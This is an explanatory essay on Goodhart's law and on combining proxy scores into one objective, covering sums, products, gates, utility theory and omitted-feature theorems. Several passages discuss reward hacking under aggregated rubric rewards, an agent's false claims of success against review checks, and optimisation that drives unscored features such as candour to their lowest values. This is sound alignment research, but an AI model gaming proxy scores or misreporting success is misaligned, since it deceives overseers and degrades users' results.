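# Combining several proxy scores into one objective: Goodhart's law and products of scores

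## A target, its proxies and the rules for combining them

Many goals, such as educating pupils or training a chatbot to give helpful answers, can't be measured directly. People therefore measure something else, such as test scores or user ratings, and try to raise that. The goal itself is the target, and the measurable quantity they optimise in its place is a proxy. A single proxy often looks too crude, so a designer may score every option on several proxies and combine the scores into one number to maximise. The function that combines the scores, such as addition or multiplication, is the aggregation rule. The choice of rule matters because, under some rules, a hard search for the highest combined number may find an option with one enormous score and zero on the others.

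### Why people optimise proxies, and how proxies fail

People usually use a proxy because the real target is expensive to measure. OpenAI wants its language models to give helpful and factually accurate responses, but only careful human checking can establish whether they do. It therefore trains a reward model to predict which responses people will prefer, and optimises its language models to score well on those predictions. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth adds that a full account of what people value is probably too complicated to write down. His everyday examples of proxies include step counts for health, GDP for welfare and citation counts for good research.

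The danger in this is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. In a 1975 paper on British monetary management, he wrote that an observed statistical regularity tends to collapse once "pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant's 2018 paper *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." ("Target" here means whatever people aim at, which is the proxy in the vocabulary above.) *Goodhart's Law*, a reference page on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, illustrates it with a story about Soviet planners who graded a factory on the number of shoes it made. The factory responded by making large numbers of tiny shoes.

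*Goodhart Taxonomy* (Garrabrant, 2017) divides Goodhart's law into four mechanisms and illustrates each with basketball. Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Choosing the highest proxy value also selects for cases where the proxy overstates the target, so a random seven-footer is probably a worse player than the best one, who is 6 ft 3. Extremal Goodhart arises because very high proxy values lie outside the range where the correlation with the target was observed; the tallest man on record, at 8 ft 11, needed leg braces to walk. Causal Goodhart occurs when the proxy correlates with the target but does not cause it; for example, taking up basketball does not make a person taller. Adversarial Goodhart occurs when other agents learn which proxy is being used and manipulate it for their own ends, as when aspiring players lie about their height.

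Manheim and Garrabrant built their models for a single metric and say only in a footnote that several metrics follow similar dynamics. That seems right for each score taken alone, but combining scores adds the problem of neglect, where one feature falls while the combined score rises. This can happen when effort shifts from that feature to another.

The damage any of this does depends on optimisation pressure, meaning how hard someone searches the options or trains a system to raise the score. OpenAI measures it with a procedure called best-of-n, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, is then ln n − (n − 1)/n, in units called nats. Keeping the best of 4 responses gives about 0.6 nats, and the best of 64 about 3.2. In OpenAI's work on summaries,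 reinforcement learning (training that makes high-scoring outputs more likely) typically reached around 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n would need some 60,000 samples to get that far. A proxy that looks sound under light selection may therefore fail under stronger optimisation.

### Parts of a target and repeated estimates of it

A component proxy measures one part of the target, as accuracy and clarity each measure part of what makes an answer good. A redundant proxy is one of several noisy estimates of the whole target, such as one of three examiners' marks for the same essay. Researchers on psychological measurement make nearly the same distinction between formative and reflective models. *Position* (2025), a paper on tests for AI systems, describes a reflective model as one in which a hidden quantity generates the observed indicators. In a formative model, the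 indicators define the quantity. *Treating reflective indicators as causal-formative indicators* (2016) repeats a formative example from business, in which productivity, profitability and market share are the parts of organisational performance.

*Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research* (Kruasom, 2026) gives the equations. The reflective model is y = Λη + ε, where y is the set of indicators, η is the hidden quantity, Λ contains the strength of η's effect on each indicator, and ε is error. A composite is c = w′x, a weighted total of its components x. A causal model, η = γ′x + ζ, falls between the two, with ζ representing causes not included in x.

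A practical way to tell a component from a redundant estimate is to delete the indicator and check whether the score still measures the same thing. Deleting a redundant estimate may make the score less reliable but doesn't change what it measures, whereas deleting a component can. Correlation is a poor substitute for this test, as Kruasom points out, because indicators may correlate due to a shared method or wording, and genuine components may not correlate at all. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a manual for people who build country rankings, includes an example that is hard to classify. Across countries in 2003, the share of firms that used the internet and the share that had a website correlated at 0.88. If both estimate the same thing, an index that adds them counts it twice, giving it the sum of their weights. If they are different aspects of how firms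 adopt technology, each deserves its full weight. The handbook leaves the decision to an analysis of what the indicators mean.

Whether the scores are redundant proxies or components largely determines which rule to use. Averaging suits redundant proxies because independent errors partly cancel. If K estimates have independent errors, each with variance σ², their mean has error variance σ²/K. When one examiner gives a high mark and another a low one, the designer wants the marks to offset each other. With components, the same offset may hide a real loss. For example, high accuracy does not improve an answer that nobody can follow. Features like accuracy and clarity, each worth more when the other is high, are complements, and a product or a minimum usually represents them better than a sum.

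Averaging is less suitable when someone is trying to fool the checks. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) models a review with K independent checks on an AI agent's claims of success, where check k catches a false claim with probability sₖ and one catch is enough to make the claim unprofitable. The share of claims that can be profitably false is then at most (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…(1 − s_K). Three checks that each catch half of all false claims bring the bound down to one eighth. Each check acts as a veto instead of being averaged with the others. The bound depends heavily on independence, since three checks with the same blind spot do no better than one. Reward-model ensembles in machine learning also use redundant proxies, with several learned models scoring the same output. *RubricArmor* (2026) lists them among the prevalent defences against over-optimisation. Garrabrant suggests optimising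 one proxy and keeping a second, with independent error, out of the combination to estimate how good the chosen option is.

### Natural features

Some properties are easier to score than others because people already agree about them. A natural feature is a property of the world that different observers pick out and measure in much the same way, such as whether an object is an apple or how tall a tree is. Helpfulness is less clearly a natural feature. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that automated scoring of such qualities agrees only moderately with human consensus, at 0.3 to 0.4 on Kendall's τ, a scale on which 1 means identical rankings.

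The examples of apples and trees come from the alignment researcher John Wentworth, whose natural abstraction hypothesis is that most human concepts work this way and that a wide range of minds would arrive at roughly the same ones. He reasons that a short summary of one part of the world usually contains whatever information about it matters far away. For example, predicting where a tree's shadow will fall requires the tree's height and shape, but not the position of every leaf. David Lewis's natural properties are a related idea in philosophy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties*, Lewis counted one property as more natural than another if it has a shorter and simpler definition in terms of the perfectly natural ones.

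*Abstractions are not Natural* disputes the hypothesis and attributes almost all such agreement to similarities between the observers. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* takes a middle position and compares shared concepts to the shared body shape of sharks, ichthyosaurs and dolphins. Similar pressures in similar environments produce similar results, but the convergence may break under a different architecture or training regime. The middle position is enough for a designer who only needs two human raters to agree on a score, but it is less reassuring when the score is optimised by a machine trained quite differently from the raters. A natural concept can also be irrelevant to the target. Any two people will agree on the number of words in an answer, but a system that maximises word count will still produce bad answers.

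### Six rules and one example

Suppose an assistant has 10 units of effort to divide between the accuracy and clarity of an answer. Each unit adds either 1 point of accuracy or 2 points of clarity. The table gives each rule's formula for scores x₁ to xₙ and the split that ranks highest under that rule.

| Rule | Formula | Best accuracy and clarity | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ | 0 and 20 | 20 |
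| Weighted sum (here with weights 3 and 1) | w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ | 10 and 0 | 30 |
| Product | x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ | 5 and 10 | 50 |
| Geometric mean | (x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ)^(1/n) | 5 and 10 | 7.07 |
| Minimum rule | min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) | 6.67 and 6.67 | 6.67 |
| Gate (here accuracy of at least 6) | x₂ + … + xₙ if x₁ ≥ t, otherwise 0 | 6 and 8 | 8 |

If e of the 10 units of effort go to accuracy and the rest go to clarity, the two scores are e and 2(10 − e). Their sum is 20 − e, which is highest at e = 0, when the answer is perfectly clear and entirely wrong. Their product is 2e(10 − e), which is 0 for that answer and peaks at e = 5, an equal split of effort. The geometric mean is the square root of the product, so it ranks every option the same way, but it stays on the scale of the original scores. The minimum rule counts only the lower score, so the assistant does best when both scores are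 equal, at about 6.67.

Reweighting the sum does not produce a balanced answer. Moving a unit of effort from clarity to accuracy changes a weighted sum by w₁ − 2w₂ at every point, so the best split is always all of one or all of the other, except at exactly w₁ = 2w₂, where every split ties. Weights in a product are exponents, and changing them shifts the best split gradually. For example, squaring accuracy before multiplying moves the best split to two thirds of the effort on accuracy. The sum favors extremes partly because effort here has constant returns. In Neth's example, each further point of a feature is harder to gain than the last, and a plain sum is highest at 3.32 of each feature. Whether a sum leads to neglect therefore depends on the available options as well as on the rule.

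The choice of units can also change which split scores best. Halving the clarity scale, so that a unit of effort adds 1 point to either score, makes the sum the same for every split and moves the highest minimum to 5 and 5. The product is still highest at the equal split, because rescaling one score multiplies every option's product by the same factor. However, the product requires non-negative scores and a meaningful zero.

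A product makes it harder for a high score to offset a low one, but still allows it. Accuracy of 2.5 and clarity of 20 give the same product as accuracy of 5 and clarity of 10. The OECD handbook notes that in country indices, a surplus on one dimension can make up for a deficit on another under both linear and geometric aggregation. The rate is constant under linear aggregation but worse for low scorers under geometric aggregation. The weights in both rules therefore help set how much of one score makes up for a loss in another, although people usually choose them to reflect importance. If no amount of economic growth should excuse environmental damage, the handbook considers both rules unsuitable.

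A gate prevents other scores from making up for accuracy below its threshold. Extra accuracy above the threshold adds nothing to the score, so the assistant stops at exactly 6. Products also have a weakness when there are many factors. Some systems that grade mathematical reasoning multiply the estimated probabilities that each step is correct, and the rubric survey notes that one underestimated step can then suppress the whole solution's score. Even without such a mistake, twenty steps at 0.95 each multiply to about 0.36.

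### Three ways to fail

Neth classifies proxies by how they differ from the target. A proxy may have a simpler form than the target, cover only some of its features, or track something that is only correlated with it. These correspond fairly closely to three failures of a combined score: the wrong rule for combining scores, an omitted feature, and an error within one of the individual scores.

The wrong rule for combining scores can produce a bad optimum even when every score is accurate and every feature is included. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a short proof that this can happen with any weighted average. For example, two systems might be scored on two equally weighted dimensions, one of them critical. The first scores 0 on the critical dimension and 1 on the other, so its average of 0.5 beats that of the second, which scores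 0.4 on both. The same construction works for any number of dimensions and any positive weights. The paper concludes that an average can rank systems that have already passed a separate check on the critical dimension, but cannot replace that check.

The same problem arises when language models are trained with rubrics, which are checklists on which a judge marks each criterion as met or not. The standard reward adds up the weights of the criteria met, subtracts penalties and divides by the total positive weight. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) treats choosing the criteria and choosing how to combine them as separate decisions, and observes that under the standard sum a response can miss a critical criterion and recover the lost reward on easier ones. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*,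 describe the mechanism more generally. Fixed weights give very different sets of scores the same total, and training then drifts towards whichever score is easiest to raise. Their remedy keeps the weighted sum but shifts weight during training to scores that lag, fluctuate or stall.

No combining rule can make up for the omission of a feature that matters to the target but has no score. Neth imagines a university department that maximises its publication count. Research improves at first, but later the staff publish many variations of one paper, because the count does not measure significance or originality. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved in 2020 that when features compete for limited resources, full optimisation drives the unscored ones to their lowest possible values. Switching from a sum to a product of publications and citations would not restore originality. Neth notes that adding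 more proxies would not help either if nobody can measure the missing feature.

An error within a score is the gap between the score and the feature it is supposed to measure. Ordinary noise is fairly harmless. *Constructing Goodhart* looked for a model in which optimising a slightly wrong objective does worse than not optimising at all, and found this surprisingly hard, because more optimisation still helps on average when the noise is unrelated and of roughly constant size. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* argues that the danger depends on the tail of the error distribution. One can optimise at full strength if very large errors are vanishingly rare, but should not optimise too hard if they are uncommon yet far more frequent than under a bell curve. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) compares the tail of the error with that of the target. Optimisation remains useful when the target has the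 heavier tail. As the error's tail grows heavier, the highest scores increasingly reflect large errors instead of good options, so further optimisation first stops helping and then does harm. Most of this analysis assumes that the error is independent of the target, which is a strong assumption when a trained system can seek out the errors.

A single failure can come from both the composition of a rubric and errors in its scores. The rubric survey describes a training run by Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) in which completeness rose by 1.07 points while conciseness fell by 2.91, factual correctness by 0.85 and overall quality by 1.02. The rubric-based verifier preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without the rubric preferred the original on 78.4%. Part of the problem was that the rubric placed 90.2% of its weight on whether an answer contained certain statements, so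 longer answers packed with claims scored well. The verifier also made scoring errors. In 36.0% of its failures, it gave full credit for half of a two-part requirement, which a different aggregation rule would not have fixed.

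## Models of when a target can be written as a combination of features

### A product is a sum of logarithms

When all scores are positive, ranking options by the product of their scores gives the same order as ranking them by the sum of the logarithms. This is because the logarithm of x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ equals log x₁ + log x₂ + … + log xₙ, and a larger positive number always has a larger logarithm. Suppose one answer has accuracy 2 and clarity 16, and another has accuracy 5 and clarity 10. The first has the higher sum, 18 to 15, but the second has the higher product, 50 to 32. The second also has the higher sum of base-2 logarithms, about 5.64 (2.32 + 3.32) to 5 (1 + 4).

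Choosing between a sum and a product therefore means choosing a scale for each score. If a designer adds raw scores, an extra point counts the same whether the score is low or high. If she adds logarithms, which ranks options the same way as multiplying the scores, a doubling counts the same, so raising accuracy from 1 to 2 is worth as much as raising it from 5 to 10. The logarithm falls without limit as a score approaches zero, so a score close enough to zero outweighs any fixed surplus in the others. Some language model developers aim for a similar effect by passing each reward through a log-sigmoid function, which flattens out at high values, before adding the rewards.

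A product of scores and the sum of their logarithms rank every answer identically, which makes it harder to tell whether two features are complements. Raising accuracy from 5 to 6 adds 10 to the product if clarity is 10 but only 2 if clarity is 2, which is how complements behave. On the base-2 logarithmic scale, the same improvement adds 0.26 in both cases. Knowing which answers people prefer isn't enough to determine which scale is right. One also needs to know how much better one answer is than another, which choices between gambles can reveal.

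### When some sum gives the right ranking

Economists and psychologists have studied when a target's ranking can be reproduced by adding up feature scores, with each feature measured on a suitable scale. The central condition is independence, which means that if two options have the same score on one feature, changing that shared score must not change their order. For example, a reader may prefer the more accurate of two short answers even though the other is clearer. If her ranking satisfies independence, she will still prefer it when both answers are long, because the rate at which she trades accuracy against clarity can't depend on length.

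Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that independence is enough for an additive ranking under certain technical conditions, and Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky gave an algebraic treatment in 1971. *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations* (Wakker, 1988) combined the two approaches into a more general theorem. It assumes that at least three features affect the ranking and that each can vary without gaps. A continuous additive formula V₁(x₁) + … + Vₙ(xₙ) then exists exactly when the ranking is complete (any two options can be compared), transitive, continuous (roughly, tiny changes in the features never reverse a strict preference) and independent. The ranking determines the scales Vᵢ except for their zero points and common unit.

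With only two features, independence is too weak. Any rule that always rewards more of each feature satisfies it, including rules that are not sums on any scale. Take a rule that adds accuracy, clarity and whichever of the two is lower. Accuracy 0 with clarity 2 totals 2, and so does accuracy 1 with clarity 0.5. Accuracy 1 with clarity 4 totals 6, and so does accuracy 2 with clarity 2. If the ranking came from some sum f(accuracy) + g(clarity), these ties would give two equations:

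f(0) + g(2) = f(1) + g(0.5)

f(1) + g(4) = f(2) + g(2)

Adding the two equations and cancelling the common terms leaves f(0) + g(4) = f(2) + g(0.5), so accuracy 0 and clarity 4 should tie with accuracy 2 and clarity 0.5. But under the rule they total 4 and 3. The Thomsen condition requires that the third tie always follow from the other two, and Wakker shows that adding it to independence is enough when there are two features.

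A product of positive scores meets these conditions, because a factor that two options share cancels when one compares them. If zeros are allowed, the product fails, because two answers with zero clarity tie however accurate they are, but at any positive clarity the more accurate one wins. The minimum rule fails for a similar reason, since accuracies of 2 and 3 tie when clarity is 1 but not when it is 5. A gate also fails, because clarity has no effect until accuracy reaches the threshold. A designer who wants a true veto therefore can't get it from a sum, whatever scales she picks.

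Some targets cannot be written as a sum of feature scores or as a product of positive ones. Suppose a patient needs one of two drugs, but taking both is dangerous. The target is for her to take exactly one. Adding drug A helps if she is not taking drug B and does harm if she is. A sum with one score per drug cannot represent this, because taking drug A would have to score higher than not taking it in the first case and lower in the second. A product of positive scores fails in the same way, because its logarithm is a sum.

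The designer can make the formula work by replacing the two features with one, the number of drugs taken, and scoring 1 highest. A failure of independence may therefore mean only that she chose the wrong features. However, she has to know about the interaction to build it into a feature. Finding it is easy with two drugs, but twenty yes-or-no features have over a million combinations.

Additivity is also harder to test than the theorem suggests. Real tests use a finite list of options, where independence is not enough to guarantee additivity. Wakker notes that the exact conditions for finite cases form an infinite sequence, so there is no straightforward way to check them all. A single reversal disproves additivity, but a few dozen comparisons without one are only weak evidence for it.

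### Two features under uncertainty

A person's preferences between gambles show how much better they consider one option than another. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome so that the person prefers whichever gamble has the higher average utility. Two utility functions that rank every gamble identically can differ only in their unit and zero point, so taking the logarithm of a utility function can change how it ranks gambles.

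Keeney (1971), in *Risk Independence and Multiattributed Utility Functions*, used this to derive a formula for two features. Accuracy is utility independent of clarity if a person's preferences between gambles on accuracy, at any fixed level of clarity, do not depend on that level. Let x be accuracy, y clarity, and x₀ and y₀ reference levels with u(x₀, y₀) = 0. Utility independence then means that u(x, y) = f(y)u(x, y₀) + g(y), where f(y) is positive. If clarity is also utility independent of accuracy, a matching equation holds with x and y swapped. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives an expression in x alone on one side and an expression in y alone on the other. They can be equal for every x and y only if both are a constant, k, and the result is

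u(x, y) = u(x, y₀) + u(x₀, y) + k·u(x, y₀)·u(x₀, y).

A more convenient version comes from Keeney and Howard Raiffa's textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, which Panchal, in *Multi-attribute Utility Theory*, sets out for engineering students:

u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + (1 − k₁ − k₂)u₁u₂

Here u₁ and u₂ run from 0 at the worst level of each feature to 1 at the best. The weight k₁ is the utility of the best accuracy with the worst clarity, and k₂ is the utility of the worst accuracy with the best clarity. The three weights sum to 1 because an answer with the best accuracy and the best clarity has utility 1.

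If k₁ and k₂ are both 0.1, the product term has a weight of 0.8. A perfectly accurate answer that nobody can follow then has a utility of 0.1, while one that scores 0.5 on both features has 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.3. If both weights are 0.5, the product term disappears and both answers have a utility of 0.5. If both are 0, only the product remains. If both are 1, the product term has a weight of −1, and a full score on either feature is enough for a utility of 1.

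Panchal separates these cases with a test that compares two coin tosses. The first is between an answer that is accurate and clear and an answer that is neither. The second is between an accurate but unclear answer and a clear but inaccurate one. Both tosses give the same chance of accuracy and the same chance of clarity, so someone with an additive utility function is indifferent between them. The features are complements if the person prefers the first toss and substitutes if they prefer the second. With k₁ = k₂ = 0.1, the first toss has an expected utility of 0.5 and the second 0.1, so the features are complements.

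The formula with a product term can also be written as a pure product of shifted scores. For k₁ = k₂ = 0.1 it becomes 1 + 80u = (1 + 8u₁)(1 + 8u₂). Each factor runs from 1 to 9, so the worst clarity sharply reduces an answer's value but does not by itself make it zero. The formula therefore covers a range of rules from a sum to a strict product, and the designer can find where her target falls in that range by estimating k₁ and k₂. Keeney stresses that she then needs to assess only a curve for each feature and two further utilities, rather than every pair of accuracy and clarity levels.

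The conditions still exclude some targets. In the drug example, preferences about drug A reverse when the patient takes drug B, so f(y) would have to change sign. The number of utilities required also grows quickly with the number of features. Even if each feature is utility independent of all the others, Keeney's general result requires the utility of every combination of high and low levels, which means 64 utilities for six features. *Multiplicative Utility Functions* gives conditions under which the function must be either additive or multiplicative, which reduces the number of weights to one per feature. It needs only as many conditions as there are features, and each concerns either a trade-off between two features or gambles on one. The paper sketches an application with six features to the development of Mexico City's airport.

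### Products whose units cancel

A product can also follow from the definitions of the features, without any assumptions about preferences. One example is 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a careers charity's guide to choosing which problem to work on. Its three factors are scale (or importance), solvability (or tractability) and neglectedness. According to *ITN framework*, Holden Karnofsky first developed the approach around 2013, and Owen Cotton-Barratt produced the quantitative version in late 2014. In that version the factors multiply as follows:

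(good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar) = good done ÷ extra dollar

For example, suppose that solving a problem would save 1 million years of healthy life, that doubling the resources would solve 10% of it, and that people currently spend $10 million a year on it. Each percentage point solved is worth 10,000 years, each 1% increase in resources solves 0.1% of the problem, and an extra dollar is a 0.00001% increase. Multiplying these three factors gives 0.01 years of healthy life per dollar. A direct calculation gives the same result, since spending another $10 million would save 100,000 years. A weighted sum of the three factors would have no meaningful unit.

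Although the algebra is exact, its inputs are estimates. The value of one more dollar depends on the rate of progress at current spending, but 80,000 Hours asks how much doubling that spending would achieve. If returns diminish logarithmically, as it thinks most likely, a doubling solves only ln 2, or about 69%, of what the current rate would suggest. This error is the same for every problem, so it doesn't affect the ranking. But overstating one problem's solvability tenfold overstates its final answer tenfold, which can change the ranking.

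The guide also uses the equivalence between multiplying factors and adding their logarithms. Spending on different problems varies too widely for an ordinary scale. Global health receives about $300 billion a year, while opposing factory farming receives under $100 million. 80,000 Hours therefore scores each factor so that two extra points mean ten times as much, and adds the scores.

This preserves the product except at the bottom of the scale. The lowest solvability score, 0, means that doubling resources would solve 0.01% of the problem, while a problem on which no progress is possible would need a score of minus infinity. If such a problem were scored 0 for solvability and given the highest scores in the guide's tables for scale and neglectedness (16 and 12), it would total 28. In the guide, that total corresponds to saving a million years of healthy life per extra worker each year. A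 zero factor would make a product zero, but when the logarithmic score has a floor, it only lowers the total by a fixed amount, which high scores on the other factors can outweigh.

### Scores as probabilities

Many targets are lists of requirements, all of which an option must meet. If each score is the probability that the option meets one requirement, the natural combined score is the probability that it meets all of them. The product of the scores equals that probability if the requirements are independent given the option, meaning that learning that the option meets one requirement doesn't change the probability that it meets another. Requirements such as accuracy and clarity may still be correlated across answers, as long as the scores already reflect whatever makes one answer better than another.

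If the requirements are not independent, the product of their scores can be far from the probability that an option meets them all. Ten scores of 0.9 multiply to about 0.35, but the true probability could be anything from 0 to 0.9. It is 0 if the ten failures, each with a 10% chance, never overlap, because their chances then add up to 100% and one of them is certain to happen. It is 0.9 if the failures always happen together. In general, the probability that an option meets all n requirements is at most the lowest score, and at least the sum of the scores minus (n − 1), or 0 if that is negative. These limits are called the Fréchet inequalities.

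Each of three familiar aggregation rules is exact under a different pattern of failures, as the figures for ten scores of 0.9 show.

| How failures overlap | Rule that gives the exact probability | Probability of meeting all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Sum of the scores, minus 9 | 0 |
| Independently | Product | 0.35 |
| Always | Minimum | 0.9 |

When requirements are dependent, multiplying their probabilities can misrank answers as well as misestimate the chance of meeting every requirement. Suppose one answer has a 0.7 chance of meeting each of two requirements, and both depend on whether the writer understood the question, so they succeed or fail together. Another has a 0.8 chance on each, but its failures never coincide, perhaps because fixing either fault would cause the other. The first answer is more likely to meet both requirements, with a chance of 0.7 against 0.6, but the product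 ranks the second higher, at 0.64 against 0.49.

High scores leave less room for this error. Ten scores of 0.99 multiply to 0.904, and the true probability must lie between 0.9 and 0.99. A designer can also remove the independence assumption by changing what the scores measure. The probability of meeting every requirement equals the probability of meeting the first, times the probability of meeting the second given the first, and so on. A grader of mathematical reasoning could therefore estimate the chance that each step is correct given that all earlier steps were. If those estimates are exact, their product is too, though judging a step given the earlier ones may be harder than judging it alone.

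### How close the scores have to be

Even if the target really is a product of n features, nobody can measure the features perfectly. How much is lost by maximising a product of slightly wrong scores has a simple answer when the errors have a known limit. Write tᵢ(x) for the logarithm of option x's true value on feature i, and sᵢ(x) for the logarithm of its measured score. Suppose the two never differ by more than δ, for any feature or any option. Let T(x) and S(x) be the sums of the true and measured logarithms, so that T and S never differ by more than nδ. If x* is the best option for the target and x̂ is the option with the highest measured product, then

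T(x̂) ≥ S(x̂) − nδ ≥ S(x*) − nδ ≥ T(x*) − 2nδ.

The first and last steps use the limit on the errors, and the middle step holds because x̂ has the highest measured score. Exponentiating both sides shows that the target value of x̂ is at least e^(−2nδ) times the best possible target value.

With five features and δ = 0.1, which allows each score to be off by about 10%, the guarantee is e^(−1), or 37% of the best value. This worst case can occur. Suppose the best option has a true value of 100 and all five of its scores are too low by the full amount. Its measured product is 61. An option with a true value of 37 and five scores that are too high by the full amount also measures 61, so the designer may choose it. The result would be better if the errors partly cancelled. To guarantee 90% of the best value with five features, each score must be within about 1%.

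The condition is demanding because the limit must hold for every option. A designer usually checks her scores on a sample of ordinary options, but the highest-scoring option may be one that nobody has seen before. A score that is accurate on 999,999 options out of a million guarantees nothing if a search can find the remaining one. Goodhart's law can therefore cause serious damage only if at least one score is badly wrong on some option the search can reach. The guarantee also fails if a feature that matters to the target has no score, since no value of δ accounts for the missing feature.

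Taking logarithms makes it especially important to measure scores near zero accurately. Measuring a true value of 0.001 as 0.01 is a negligible error on the original scale, but it multiplies the product by ten. Adding a small constant to every score, as the shifted product in the utility formula does, reduces this problem but weakens the veto.

The condition is also stricter than the proof requires. Scores must not be too high on any option, because the search might choose it, but they can safely be too low on every option except the best. A designer who can't make a score accurate everywhere should therefore prefer one that errs low on unfamiliar options, provided it still gives a high score to at least one very good option.

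### Two reasons to expect suitable features

Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, that different minds tend to arrive at the same concepts, gives one reason to hope that scores will stay reliable on unfamiliar options. If accuracy is one of these natural concepts, a system that learns to recognise it in ordinary answers has probably learned the same property that people mean by the word, so its scores should stay close to the truth on answers nobody has checked. Gas pressure is a clear example of such a concept. The only ways to raise the pressure in a box are to add gas, heat the gas or shrink the box, and a good gauge responds correctly to all three. Exam marks are a less clear example, because a pupil can raise them by memorising past answers or cheating as well as by learning the subject.

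However, many features people care about depend on their own reactions as well as on the world. Sugar in tea and sugar in petrol are the same substance, but only the second counts as contamination, because the word implies that the result is bad. "Flourishing" also implies approval. A system could learn every natural regularity in chemistry and biology and still misapply such words in a new situation. A designer could define them in terms of people's reactions, but the system would then have to predict reactions to things nobody has yet experienced. The hypothesis therefore supports a score for temperature more than one for helpfulness.

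The deontic sufficiency hypothesis concerns only part of what people value. David Dalrymple, a researcher known as Davidad, proposed it in 2022 as part of the Open Agency Architecture, a plan for powerful AI in which people would check an AI system's proposed actions against a formal model of the world. The hypothesis is that people can find a set of understandable features of possible futures, each with a value of 0 or below, such that humanity very probably avoids an existential catastrophe if all the features are near 0. It also holds that bringing all these features near 0 at once is feasible with available technology.

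Such features behave like logarithmic scores. If sᵢ is the value of a feature, e^(sᵢ) is a factor between 0 and 1, and the product of the factors is near 1 only if every feature is near 0. Since no factor can exceed 1, a high value on one feature can't make up for a low value on another. A product of 0.9 requires every feature to be at least −0.105. Small shortfalls also accumulate, so twenty features at −0.01 give a product of about 0.82.

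The feasibility condition, that all the features can reach 0 together, matters as much as the upper limit. Without it, maximising the product can still sacrifice one of the features. For example, values of −5 and 0 beat −3 and −3 because they have the higher sum. A minimum rule would choose −3 and −3 instead. Dalrymple has also described a guardian AI that would use such a rule, ranking outcomes by whichever citizen fares worst.

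The hypothesis is more modest than a formula for human values because the features only have to be sufficient for safety. Keeping the volume below 80 decibels can protect someone's hearing without requiring any understanding of music. Similarly, the features may reject many safe futures, as long as they accept some safe ones and no catastrophic ones. Dalrymple hopes to build most of the features from violations of boundaries, such as the one between a person's body and its surroundings. Violence and pandemics cross that boundary, but cancer develops inside it, so a system with only these features would have no reason to cure cancer.

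However, the two conditions are in tension. A limit strict enough to prevent every harmful intrusion on people's bodies might also forbid ordinary activities, since car exhaust and a stranger's cough cross the same boundary as a weapon. A looser limit is easier to satisfy but may allow small effects that add up to a catastrophe. An AI system with great influence also has more opportunities over decades than over a few weeks to cause harm that the features miss. Dalrymple's optimism rests largely on work by Andrew Critch and Garrabrant towards a mathematical definition of boundaries. That work makes it more plausible that people can state the features precisely, but it does not show that any set of them is both strict enough and achievable.

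## Models of what happens to features that have no score

Suppose the assistant that divides 10 units of effort between accuracy and clarity also needs candour (admitting what is uncertain) to give a good answer. Each unit of effort adds 1 point of accuracy, 2 points of clarity or 1 point of candour. The target is the product of the three features, which is highest when each gets a third of the effort: 3.33 × 6.67 × 3.33, or about 74.

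Now suppose the designer can score only accuracy and clarity, and multiplies the two. The product rewards spending on both of these features but not on candour, so the assistant spends 5 units on each and nothing on candour. The combined score is 50 and the target is 0. If the assistant has to reserve one unit for candour, it splits the other 9 equally, and the target reaches 4.5 × 9 × 1 = 40.5. With a sum, the target would stay at 0 even with that unit reserved, because the assistant would put all 9 remaining units into clarity.

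A rough minimum for candour recovers most of the loss. Reserving 2 units for candour brings the target to 64, and reserving 3 brings it to 73.5. So a designer who can't score candour precisely may still gain a lot by requiring some of it.

### Why an omitted feature falls to its lowest value

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general version of this result. In its model, the world has L features, and each feature i has a lowest possible value bᵢ. A state s of the world is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is a continuous function that rises whenever any feature rises. The target U is also continuous and strictly increasing in every feature. The proxy is continuous too, but it depends on only some of the features and is strictly increasing in each of those. An AI system moves through feasible states until the proxy approaches its highest feasible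 value.

If the system settles on a final state, every feature without a score is at its lowest value there. Suppose candour were still above its minimum. Lowering it slightly would not change the proxy, which does not depend on candour, but it would free resources, because higher values of any feature require more of them. The system could use those resources to raise accuracy a little while staying within the limit. That would increase the proxy, so the original state did not have the highest possible proxy value, as a final state must.

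The proof covers any aggregation rule that is strictly increasing in each score, including any sum with positive weights and any product of positive scores. A minimum rule is not strictly increasing, since raising one score does nothing when another is lower, but the same argument works if the system uses the freed resources to raise every scored feature slightly. The designer therefore can't protect candour by combining the scores differently. As Neth notes, the proof also doesn't use the assumptions about the target, so the target can have any form.

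Reducing an omitted feature to its lowest value doesn't always make the answer worse. If the target were the sum of accuracy, clarity and candour, the best answer would still have 20 points of clarity and no candour. Whether optimisation does harm depends on how important the feature is to the target.

### When the target gets worse

The second theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell gives a condition under which the harm has no limit. For every u, the states that satisfy the cost limit and have a target value of at least u must form a closed and bounded set. Neth calls this condition Compactness. Loosely, it means that a large enough move in any direction either exceeds the cost limit or lowers the target value below u. Compactness holds exactly when, for every u and every proxy that omits a feature, optimising the proxy brings the target value to u or below, provided that an omitted feature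 can fall far enough.

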